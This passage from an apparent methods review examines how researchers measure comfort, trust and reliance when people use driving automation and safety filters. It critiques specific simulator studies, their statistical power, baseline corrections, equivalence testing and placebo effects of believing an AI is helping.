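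The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from heart rate, gaze direction and facial expression. Their best model for comfort explained only 17% of the variation, perhaps partly because people were comfortable most of the time. Their best model for trust chose the right score in 94% of cases, but this figure may be too high. The researchers filled in the values between the trust ratings and cut the recordings into ten-second pieces that started a tenth of a second apart. Neighbouring pieces are almost identical, so if the researchers used some for training and others for testing, the model would do much worse with a new person than it did in the test.

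### Being driven by a copy of oneself

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a moving simulator to test whether people are most comfortable in a car that drives as they do. They recruited 42 people, but ten had to stop because of motion sickness, leaving 32.

Participants first steered along a five-kilometre country road with more than 30 bends, supposedly to get to know it, while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers secretly recorded their steering. The car then drove each participant along the same road in four styles, in both dry and rainy weather. One style replayed the participant's own drive. The "passive" style accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, the "rail" style kept to the middle of the lane, and the "sportive" style cut corners and took bends harder.

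| Style | Average comfort rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 |
| Rail | 7.92 |
| Own driving | 7.06 |
| Sportive | 5.80 |

Participants found the passive style significantly more comfortable than the replay of their own driving, which only 18% clearly recognised as theirs. Ratings during the drive helped to explain this preference. Oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed with every style except the passive one, which gave the trucks more room, although few participants had consciously noticed this.

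Participants had practised for only 15 minutes in an unfamiliar simulator, so the replay of their driving may have included clumsy steering that they would not do in their own car. The experiment therefore does not show that people dislike their normal way of driving. Peng and colleagues found that participants were more comfortable when the car's speed and its jerk in the direction of travel were closer to their own driving, but less comfortable when its sideways jerk was closer.

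### Simulators that do not move

Drivers in a fixed simulator can see a jolt but cannot feel it, so Oh and colleagues asked about a "smooth" drive rather than a "comfortable" one. Drivers could judge smoothness from the picture, the steering wheel and the on-screen cues that marked each correction.

Such a rating can help compare two systems in the same simulator. When one group rates its drive as smoother and the recorded jerk is also lower, as with the HCSF compared with the LRSF, drivers probably noticed a real difference in abruptness. The rating cannot show how comfortable either system would be on the road, or whether it would make people sick. The recorded jerk may also differ from a real car's, because, as Haselberger and colleagues point out, people tend to drive too fast and accelerate too hard without motion cues.

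A moving simulator can reproduce only some of the accelerations people feel in a real car. The platform that de Winkel and colleagues used could travel 0.51 metres either way from its centre, but an acceleration that peaks at 2 m/s² with a jerk of 2 m/s³ would carry it more than 12 metres. They had to leave out such long, strong accelerations, which are typical of firm but gradual braking. Experiments in real vehicles don't have this limit, but researchers cannot safely let participants crash.

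## Measuring trust and reliance

A driver can feel at ease even when the car is about to make a mistake, so researchers want to know how much drivers trust a system, how they use it, and whether their trust matches what the system can do.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance can differ from trust. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system but steer anyway because they enjoy driving. Trust can also be well calibrated in one situation and badly calibrated in another.

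Suppose a system steers well on an open motorway but often fails at roadworks, and two drivers rate their trust in it from 1 to 7:

| | Open motorway | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Driver B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Driver A has the higher average but is more likely to be looking away when the system fails. Walker and colleagues consider too much trust most dangerous at lower levels of automation, where the driver must supervise constantly.

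Trust can also rise while drivers forget what the system cannot do. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. However, drivers tend to forget limitations they have read about but never met on the road. Walker and colleagues would therefore measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by distance or time.

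Calibration, the match between drivers' trust and the system's reliability, is hard to calculate because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 and a reliability of 90% are in different units. It is easier to test whether trust rises and falls with reliability, by making the system better or worse.

### Questionnaires and single questions

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list 30 kinds of measure, 16 of which ask people about their trust or their view of the system. The most common kind was a set of questions, often just one, that researchers had written themselves. The main options for a driving experiment are:

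| Instrument | What it asks | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Agreement with 12 statements about a system, on topics such as deception, harm and reliability | After a drive, or between long blocks of driving |
| Performance, process and purpose scales | How well the system works, how it works and why its designers built it | When researchers want to know why drivers trust it |
| Situational scales | Trust in the system during one event, such as overtaking in rain | Straight after the event |
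| Repeated single question | How much the driver trusts the system now | During a drive, when trust may change quickly |

The trust scale that Jian and two colleagues published in 2000 is the most widely used of those that researchers cite by name. Kohn and colleagues report that later studies found it less sensitive than other measures and positively biased, meaning it makes trust look higher than it is. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of a tool for judging weather hazards in aviation, mentions skewed scores on what appears to be the same scale, but its own scores were roughly bell-shaped. A bell shape does not rule out bias, because it would stay the same if everyone scored half a point too high.

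A positive bias matters most when researchers interpret a score by itself, for example by treating 5 out of 7 as proof that drivers trust a system. It matters less when they compare two groups that answered the same questions, since it probably raises both scores. In the weather study, average trust was significantly higher with a version of the tool that gave moderate support (4.57) than with the basic version (4.02).

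Scales built on performance, process and purpose distinguish between reasons for trust. A driver in the racing study might have believed that the HCSF would keep the car on the track (performance) without understanding why it braked early (process). In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) examined one such scale, developed by Chancey and colleagues. The results of this study suggest that the Chancey and Jian scales measure different things, so researchers should not treat their scores as interchangeable.

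Situational scales are useful because a driver may trust a car in general but not trust it to overtake. Trust during a particular event also depends on the weather and on the driver's confidence in their own ability. But answering several questions after every event interrupts the drive.

A single question takes only a moment to answer, but researchers can't learn from it why a driver trusts or distrusts the system, and the answer is usually less precise than an average of several. Some researchers ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. All of these instruments require drivers to rate a system, so answers from drivers who had no assistant are hard to interpret.

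Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, asked 70 students to rate their trust every 25 seconds while they played Tetris in a simulated self-driving car. For some students, the car gave false alarms or missed hazards. An algorithm then divided the students by three patterns of trust that an overall average would have hidden: 31 were "believers", whose trust tended to rise; 23 were "oscillators", whose trust went up and down; and 16 were "disbelievers", whose trust fell or stayed low.

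However, the algorithm also used the students' personality, their emotions and the kind of errors their car made. Some students may have been classed as "disbelievers" partly because their car missed four hazards, so the three groups may not be three types of person.

### Behavioural and physiological signs

Behaviour and bodily signals have the advantage that researchers can record them without interrupting the drive. Each has other possible explanations besides trust:

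| Sign | Usual interpretation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system off or taking over | Less trust | Enjoyment of driving, confidence in one's own skill, a reward for driving well |
| Looking away from the road | More trust | An absorbing video, tiredness |
| Hands high on the steering wheel | Less trust | Habit, instructions, preparing to respond to an alert |
| Slow reaction to a failure | More trust | Distraction, a mild hazard |
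| Sweating or a faster heartbeat | Less trust | Excitement, effort, a difficult task |

Workload is a particular problem, since busy people may leave automation on only because they have no attention to spare. *Transparent systems, opaque results* points out that a harder task can make people depend more on automation but trust it less, because the automation makes more errors.

Self-confidence also affects reliance. According to Kohn and colleagues, Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A skilled racing driver might therefore trust a safety filter and still want to switch it off. Researchers can check for this by asking drivers how confident they are that they can do the task alone.

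Response speed is ambiguous in another way, because researchers take quick acceptance of a system's advice as a sign of trust but a quick reaction to its failure as a sign of distrust. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction times as mixed.

Some signs of trust or reliance also suit only certain kinds of assistance. Looking away is informative when the car drives itself and the driver has something else to do, but a driver who shares the steering has to watch the road. If a safety filter stays on throughout an experiment, researchers cannot use switching it off as a sign of distrust. They could instead check whether drivers brake later, which may mean they expect the filter to step in, but people also brake later when they are tired or have learned the bend.

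Physiological signs are even less specific. Skin conductance rises with sweat, which can come from stress or pleasant excitement, and a racing game produces both. Electrodes on the hands also get in the way of steering. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or variations in heart rhythm as the main measure of trust. Brain recordings can show surprise when automation makes an error, but they need special equipment and training, and this use is still experimental.

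### The Graz experiment

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust with ratings and two behavioural signs. Forty people aged 19 to 52 each made three drives of about 15 minutes on a simulated motorway. The car drove itself at Level 3, so participants could watch YouTube on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety. Glasses with cameras recorded where they looked. Eight times per drive, an experimenter asked over an intercom, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", and participants answered from 1 to 7.

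The first drive was sunny and the system worked well. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half of their payment depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
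| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were significant, and Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The rain, the swerves and the threat to drivers' payment came together, so the experiment cannot show which change drivers responded to. The swerves also meant the system was performing worse. Drivers may have taken over more often to protect their payment, whatever their level of trust.

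Everyone did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order would, if anything, have hidden the effect, because trust usually grows with use. This is reasonable for the trust ratings, but people might also have looked at the videos less in the second drive because they were getting bored with them.

In the third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the other half. In the early group, trust fell significantly after the first failure. It was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings.

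Ebinger and colleagues describe this as a full recovery, but they tested it only in the 20 drivers of the early group, too few to rule out a small lasting loss of trust. These drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but their attention returned to the video faster than their trust recovered. If that difference is real, some drivers went back to watching videos before they fully trusted the car again. The researchers caution that they do not have enough data to confirm this.

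### What a questionnaire at the end would miss

After the early failures, drivers had about 11 minutes of normal driving left, enough time for their trust to recover, so a single questionnaire at the end would probably have shown little effect. After the late failures, they had only about three minutes left, so many would have answered the same questionnaire before their trust had recovered.

The following invented ratings show how the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In both drives, one failure lowers trust from 6 to 4, and trust then recovers at the same rate.

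| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.00 |
| Late failure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.25 |

The late failure did more harm when measured by the last rating, but the early failure did more when measured by the average. Ebinger and colleagues think a similar difference in measurement explains why two earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed. One used a questionnaire at the end and found late failures worse, while the other added up ratings from the whole session and found early failures worse.

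To avoid both problems, Ebinger and colleagues compared the ratings just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.629). But each group had only 20 people, so the true difference could be as much as about 19 percentage points.

Repeated questions can also reveal what the researchers are interested in, for example when a participant hears the trust question ten seconds after a dangerous swerve.

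### The Old Dominion study

In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) at Old Dominion University in Virginia compared questionnaires with the position of drivers' hands. They analysed videos of 25 people in a simulated self-driving car. Each person went through eight near misses, in which an experimenter in a linked simulator drove another car towards a planned collision point.

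The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, hold a foot over the brake and watch the road, as in a Level 2 car. They told the other group that the simulation would handle everything, as in a Level 3 car, and that they should be ready to take over if prompted.

The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top) at five moments around each collision alert, from 1.5 seconds before it to half a second after. An earlier study had linked higher hand positions to lower trust. Participants also filled in the Jian scale and the performance, process and purpose scale before and after the near misses.

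| Average score | Level 2 instructions | Level 3 instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 2.45 | Significant (p = 0.007) |
| Jian scale | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| Performance, process and purpose scale | 6.88 | 8.53 | Not significant (p = 0.19) |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that the Level 2 group trusted the car less and that the questionnaires may not have detected this. They suggest that by the time drivers answered, their memory of how much they had trusted the car may have faded.

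A simpler explanation is that participants followed their instructions. The researchers asked only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, and that group's hands were higher on it. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that instructions may have affected behaviour but discuss only the instruction to the Level 3 group to be ready to take over.

The questionnaire results also do not clearly conflict with the hand positions, since both average scores were lower in the Level 2 group, as the hand positions would suggest. If the groups had 12 and 13 people, the difference on the performance, process and purpose scale was about 0.5 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3. The difference in hand position, about 1.2 standard deviations, lies inside that interval. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only slightly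 more than 20% of the time.

To show that the two kinds of measure disagree, the researchers would have had to test whether the gap in hand position was larger than the gap in trust scores. Finding that one gap was significant and the other was not doesn't show this.

The researchers found only one significant correlation between hand position and the questionnaires. In the Level 3 group, people with higher hands reported less distrust, although the researchers had assumed that higher hands indicate more. This may be a coincidence. If they ran ten independent tests, for example on five aspects of trust in two groups, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%.

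Drivers' hands also moved up very slightly just before the alert and as it sounded. Petkac and colleagues interpret this as a loss of trust, but drivers who see another car coming may simply be getting ready to steer. A better experiment would give everyone the same instructions and vary how reliably the car drives.

### How closely trust and reliance are related

The Old Dominion study is weak evidence of a gap between trust and reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of research on many kinds of automation, provides better evidence. It found a low average correlation between people's trust and their reliance (termed "dependence" in the paper). In experiments that made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

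An earlier version of the review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance, which means that differences in trust explained only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people.

Patton found that trust was more strongly related to monitoring. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but that average combines only three correlations, two from one study of 35 people and one from a study of six.

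These are correlations across people, and they can be low even if trust affects what each person does. Suppose two drivers rate their trust as 6 and 4, and both leave the system on 80% of the time. After a failure, their ratings fall to 4 and 2, and both leave it on 40% of the time. At both points, the driver who trusts the system more does not use it more, yet each driver's trust and use fell together. The Graz results fit this pattern, since the same drivers on average trusted the car less, took over more and watched the road more when the risk was higher.

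Trust and reliance do not always change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge online whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. An automated aid then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

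Participants' willingness to switch to the aid's answer followed the aid's accuracy, changing in different directions in the two groups (p < 0.001), although neither group's trend was significant alone. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. The researchers suspect that participants could not tell how well they were doing and that feedback would have affected their trust. Drivers usually get such feedback because they can see when the car leaves its lane.

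A US Army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found a similar gap among professionals. Seventeen military aviators handled four computer tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when a message suggested it, and they filled in the Jian scale after each trial.

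Trust scores did not significantly predict how long the aviators used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed the suggestions. Aviators followed suggestions more often when they felt busier. They used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict use.

The report does not rule out a weak relationship between trust and use. With one trust score and one measure of use per person, a correlation among 17 people would have to be almost 0.5 to be significant. The aviators did four trials each, which helps somewhat, but researchers would need about 350 people to detect a correlation of 0.15 in four out of five experiments.

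## Comparing separate groups of drivers

Oh and colleagues gave each of their 83 drivers one filter or none and compared answers from different people. This design avoids several sources of bias that arise when each driver tries both filters and says which felt better, but it needs many more drivers and makes ratings harder to compare.

### Why each driver gets one condition

Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, sorts the risks of giving people several conditions into practice, carry-over and sensitization.

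Drivers improve with practice. If every driver in the racing study had used the LRSF first and the HCSF second, the ten extra minutes of practice would have favoured the HCSF. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which different people take the conditions in different orders (three conditions allow six) so that practice helps each condition equally. Greenwald warns that this may not be enough, because a condition can affect beginners and practised people differently. A filter that corrects a novice at every bend has little to correct for someone who has learned the track, so an average over all the orders describes neither driver well.

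Carry-over occurs when the effect of one condition lasts into the next. Greenwald's example is a drug that is still active when the researcher tests another one. Similarly, a driver who has learned that braking late has no consequences may keep doing it after the filter is removed. Counterbalancing cancels carry-over only if the carry-over is equally strong in both directions. A long break between conditions gives a drug time to wear off but is probably less effective against a habit.

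Sensitization happens when people notice what the researchers are changing, guess what result the researchers expect and respond to that guess. A driver who tries an abrupt filter and then a gentle one can easily work out which one the researchers designed. Greenwald suggests hiding the change, for instance by making it very gradually or by varying irrelevant things at the same time, but a filter that suddenly takes over the steering would be hard to hide.

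Greenwald argues that researchers should choose a design that resembles the situation they want to learn about, rather than always using separate groups. Most people drive one car for years and get used to its assistance without comparing it to anything, which is closer to a between-subjects design. Test-driving two cars in an afternoon before buying one is closer to a within-subjects design.

### How many more drivers it takes

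Drivers differ a great deal in skill and in how generously they rate things. When each driver tries both conditions, researchers compare each person with themselves, so these differences largely cancel. With separate groups, the differences remain in the data as noise.

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of drivers needed is roughly

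drivers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63. A small correction, needed because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, raises this to 64 per group, or 128 drivers in all.

If each driver tries both conditions, the number depends on the correlation r between a person's two scores:

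drivers in total = (1 − r) × 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With a correlation of 0.6, this gives 25 people, or about 27 after the correction. The between-subjects experiment needs 128 people, almost five times as many. If each drive lasts ten minutes, it also takes 1,280 minutes of driving, compared with 540 minutes for 27 people who each drive twice.

Even if the two scores were uncorrelated, the within-subjects experiment would need only half as many people, because each person provides two scores. If the correlation were 0.8, about 15 people would be enough.

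The racing study was small by this standard, although 83 drivers is a large number for this field. Its comparison of 29 HCSF drivers with 25 unassisted drivers had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.78 standard deviations or more. It had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the adjustment for comparing three groups lowered that chance further. Studying rare events such as collisions requires even larger groups.

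### Different people, different standards

Drivers rate an experience by comparing it with something else, and drivers in separate groups may be making different comparisons. This problem is specific to ratings, and using more drivers doesn't solve it, although it does reduce the noise.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum published in 1999. One group rated how large the number 9 is on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group rated 221. The average rating for 9 was higher. Birnbaum argued that people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

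Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) found in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* that this explanation was mostly wrong for Birnbaum's numbers. On the original scale, they got the same result as Birnbaum, with an average rating of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. The order reversed when people answered with an unnumbered slider (3.79 for 221 and 2.61 for 9) and when the scale ran from 1 to 1,000. More than half of the people who judged the number 9 on the original scale had answered "9". They seem to have confused the scale with the numbers they were judging. People judging 221 could not do the same because the scale ended at 10.

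Leong and colleagues still conclude that separate groups can use different standards, even when the scale itself causes no confusion. In further experiments with the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2. The zeros in 009 suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and −2 brings to mind other negative numbers, among which it is not small.

Drivers who rate a statement such as "I felt I was in control" may judge it by different standards. Suppose one group drives with a gentle filter and compares it with their own cars, where nothing interferes. They notice each small correction and give 4 out of 5. Another group drives with an abrupt filter that takes over several times, which makes them think of fully self-driving cars. They had plenty of control by comparison, so they also give 4. The averages are equal, although anyone who tried both filters would have felt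 a clear difference. Different standards could also exaggerate a difference or create one where none exists.

### What a baseline drive repairs

In the racing study, every group first drove a session without assistance, which gave them the same recent experience to compare with. The groups are therefore less likely to have rated by widely different standards, though ten minutes with an abrupt filter may still change what a driver means by a rating of 4.

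The baseline also shows whether the groups were alike before the experiment began. Groups matched on driving experience can still differ in other ways, such as age or competitiveness. When groups of 29 and 25 are formed at random, their averages on any such trait typically differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation by chance.

The obvious way to use a baseline is to subtract it. If a generous driver goes from 5 to 4 and a strict driver goes from 3 to 2, both have lost one point, and the difference in generosity disappears. But each rating also contains some random error, and subtraction combines the errors of two ratings. If σ² is the variance of the scores in each session and r is the correlation between sessions, then

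variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − r)

This is smaller than σ² only when r is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the baseline adds more noise than it removes.

A better method is analysis of covariance, which uses the baseline to predict the later score and subtracts only the predicted part. The remaining variance, σ²(1 − r²), is never larger than with either of the other methods. The table shows roughly how many drivers per group each method needs to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power.

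| Correlation between sessions | Later score only | Change from baseline | Analysis of covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64 | 89 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 64 | 48 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 26 | 24 |

Subtraction can also overcorrect. Suppose the HCSF group started 0.3 points below the LRSF group and the correlation was 0.6. If the filters felt identical, we would expect the HCSF group to end only about 0.18 points lower, because part of the initial gap was random error. Subtracting the full 0.3 would make the HCSF look 0.12 points better than it was.

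This matters for the racing study because its first test for each rating was in effect a comparison of change scores, which works well only if the correlation is high. Overcorrection may partly explain why the gap in felt control between the two filters was larger in the change scores. It cannot explain the whole gap, since the second-session ratings differed too.

### Whether "no significant difference" means "no loss"

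Oh and colleagues conclude that the HCSF does not compromise human agency because drivers who used it did not rate their control significantly lower than unassisted drivers did. That conclusion is easier to judge if we know how large a loss of felt control the study could have failed to detect.

The standard error of a difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is

√(1/29 + 1/25) = 0.27

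The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.55 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Even if the two averages had been equal, the experiment could not have ruled out a loss of half a standard deviation. Because the unassisted group's average was higher, the interval extends beyond 0.55 in the direction of a loss. If the observed gap was 0.2 standard deviations, for example, the interval runs from a gain of 0.35 to a loss of 0.75. Adjusting for all three comparisons between groups, as the researchers did in their tests, widens the interval by about 0.1 at each end.

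A loss of 0.75 would be larger than the 0.60 that the Tokyo group measured in their earlier steering study and treated as a real drop in the sense of agency. So the racing study cannot rule out a loss that other researchers would consider important. The same applies to the conclusion that the HCSF does not compromise comfort.

Researchers often wrongly conclude that there is no effect because a result is not significant, according to Lakens (2017), a guide to testing for the absence of an effect. The fewer drivers take part in an experiment, the more likely it is that a real loss of safety or control will fail to reach significance. Treating "not significant" as proof of safety or of preserved control would therefore give designers a reason to test as few drivers as possible.

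### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

In an ordinary test, researchers check whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. In an equivalence test, they instead start from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter, and check whether the data contradict it. Lakens (2016) gives the example of doctors who want to know that a cheaper drug works no worse than the expensive one.

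To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. The most common procedure is then to run two one-sided tests, one for whether any loss is smaller than the margin and one for whether any gain is. If both are significant, the researchers can call the conditions equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins gives the same answer.

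It would not be a problem if a filter made drivers feel more in control, so the claim about agency requires only the first of these tests, called a non-inferiority test. With 29 and 25 drivers in the two groups, the 90% interval extends 0.46 standard deviations on either side of the estimated difference. If the margin is half a standard deviation, the HCSF group passes only if its average is no more than 0.04 standard deviations below the unassisted group's. An observed shortfall of 0.2 would fail because the interval would include shortfalls of up to 0.66.

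An experiment of this size would often fail even if the filter cost drivers nothing. With no true difference, it would pass the non-inferiority test a little over half of the time and the full equivalence test only about one time in eight. To pass in 80% of experiments, researchers would need roughly these numbers per group:

| Test | Margin of 0.5 standard deviations | Margin of 0.3 standard deviations |
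|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority | 50 | 140 |
| Equivalence | 70 | 190 |

The equivalence margin is the hardest part to justify. Half a standard deviation is only a convention, and it would be better to choose a difference in rating points that matters to drivers. Researchers could, for example, run a separate study to find out how far felt control has to fall before people switch a system off. They also have to fix the margin before seeing the data, because any two systems count as equivalent if the margin is large enough.

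### Believing that AI is helping

Drivers who know they have an AI assistant may feel safer or drive better simply because they expect help. Medical researchers control for this placebo effect by giving some patients a dummy pill. In the racing study, the unassisted group served the same purpose as those patients, because they too knew they might receive AI assistance.

Researchers have good reason to take participants' expectations seriously. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was adapting the task to support them, but nobody received support, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. People who believed in the AI expected to do better, and they still expected this after finishing the puzzles.

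It is also hard to talk people out of expecting an AI to help them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), the researchers told participants that a fake AI would make them perform poorly, but participants still did better and responded faster with it. Warning people that a system is unreliable may therefore not be enough to cancel the placebo effect.

Neither experiment involved driving, but the ratings in the racing study seem vulnerable to the same effect. One of the rated statements was about confidence in driving safely, which is close to what Kosch and colleagues measured. If belief in an assistant raised confidence equally in all three groups, it would not affect the differences between them.

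The groups probably did not keep the same belief about whether they had an assistant. Unassisted drivers saw none of the on-screen cues that marked each correction, and nothing stopped them from sliding off the track, so many of them must have suspected that they had no assistant. This makes them a poor placebo control, and part of the HCSF group's higher confidence could still come from knowing that they had help.

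Researchers could check this by asking drivers at the end whether they thought an assistant had been active. They could also use four groups, two with a filter and two without, and tell one group of each kind that they had a filter. This would separate the effect of the filter from the effect of believing in it, but it requires twice as many drivers and some deception. The deception would be difficult to maintain with the LRSF because drivers would almost certainly notice whether it was active.

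### Rating an assistant that does not exist

After the second session, Oh and colleagues asked all three groups about the AI assistant, including the 25 people who did not have one. The HCSF group rated the assistant significantly higher for trustworthiness and competence than the group without one did. The LRSF group's ratings on both measures fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, but this group rated the assistant significantly less predictable than the group without one did.

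These comparisons are strange, and the researchers themselves say that asking about the trustworthiness of an intervention makes sense only when a filter is active. An unassisted driver could have interpreted the question in several ways. Someone who realised that there was no assistant might strongly disagree both that they trusted it and that they felt uneasy that it might cause an accident. With the second answer reversed, that driver would score (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, the middle of the scale. Someone who thought an assistant was active but kept leaving the track might think it was doing a terrible job and answer 1 and 4, for a score of (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

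The average for the unassisted group is probably a mixture of such answers. It suggests that the placebo effect of being told about a possible assistant produced less trust than a working filter did. Judging how far people trusted the HCSF compared with a real alternative requires the comparison with the LRSF, which was not significant.

The result for predictability is even simpler to explain, because an assistant that does nothing never surprises drivers, and a real filter can hardly match that. Researchers could avoid these problems by putting these questions only to the two filter groups, or by adding an answer such as "I did not notice an assistant".

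### A crossover study with 66 people

In a crossover study, every participant tries both conditions, half in each order. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, used this design to test a controller that works much like the HCSF, making the smallest change to a person's command that keeps a robot safe. In a task simpler than driving, 66 people used a joystick to steer a small circle through an on-screen maze, moving from one target to the next as fast as they could. If they hit an obstacle, the circle went back to the last target.

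One group started without the controller and the other with it. Each person practised for two minutes before each condition and filled in a questionnaire after it. With the controller, nobody hit an obstacle, and people found the task less demanding, felt safer and finished faster. The unassisted times excluded collisions and restarts, so the time saved did not come simply from avoiding collisions.

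People also rated the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" higher with the controller (p < 0.001). Chaubey and colleagues had set out to show only that the controller would not reduce perceived control, so finding a significant increase meant they did not need a non-inferiority test. The study also had far more power than the racing study to detect such a change, because it had 66 participants who each served as their own comparison.

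Taken literally, though, the rating is wrong, because the circle always followed commands exactly without help but sometimes did not with help. Participants may have been judging whether the circle went where they wanted, which would fit the evidence that good outcomes increase the feeling of control. They also knew when the controller was helping, and may have guessed that the researchers hoped for better ratings with it. A crossover study cannot easily separate these explanations.

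The order of the conditions also mattered. People who had used the controller first were slower without it than people who had started without it. Starting without the controller did not change how fast people were with it. Chaubey and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reliance on the controller. Another possibility is that people became more careful once they knew they had lost its protection.

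Whatever its cause, this carry-over affects only one order, so counterbalancing cannot remove it. Suppose drivers need 60 seconds without help and 50 with it, but those who start with help then take 68 seconds without it. The average unassisted time over both orders is 64 seconds, so the controller seems to save 14 seconds when it really saves 10.

One solution is to compare only the first condition each person tried, which carry-over cannot affect. That turns the study into a between-subjects experiment with about 33 people per group, which has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. When Chaubey and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the controller still saved a significant amount of time, so carry-over does not fully explain the time saving. Most of the differences in ratings also remained significant, but the difference in how rushed people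 felt did not.

### Two routing studies with opposite designs

Two driving-simulator studies, run by some of the same researchers, covered similar questions about trust but used opposite designs. Both tested software that picks a route for a self-driving car by predicting how the driver's trust will change along the way. The car encountered pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks, and drivers could take over at any time.

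In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues used separate groups "to avoid participants' bias". Eleven people took a route planned with trust in mind, and eleven took a route planned without considering trust. Both routes had one pedestrian, one obstacle and one truck. The trust-based route began with the truck, which people found least worrying, and ended with the pedestrian. The other route reversed this order.

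Separate groups make sense here because trust changes with experience. Drivers who had already watched the car stop for a pedestrian on one route would start the next with a different level of trust, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of meeting the pedestrian first.

The researchers scored each drive, giving points for every incident the driver left to the car and none for incidents where the driver took over. The trust-based group scored significantly higher (F(1, 20) = 9.14, corresponding to p = 0.007). This F value implies a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 2.2, so the effect could be moderate or very large. With 11 people per group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. When only very large differences can reach significance, significant results tend to overestimate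 the effect.

The score also measured reliance more than safety, because it rewarded people for not taking over. The trust-based group also answered most of the post-drive questions more positively, but Sheng and colleagues did not report significance tests for these. A group that meets a pedestrian straight away may judge the rest of the drive by a different standard.

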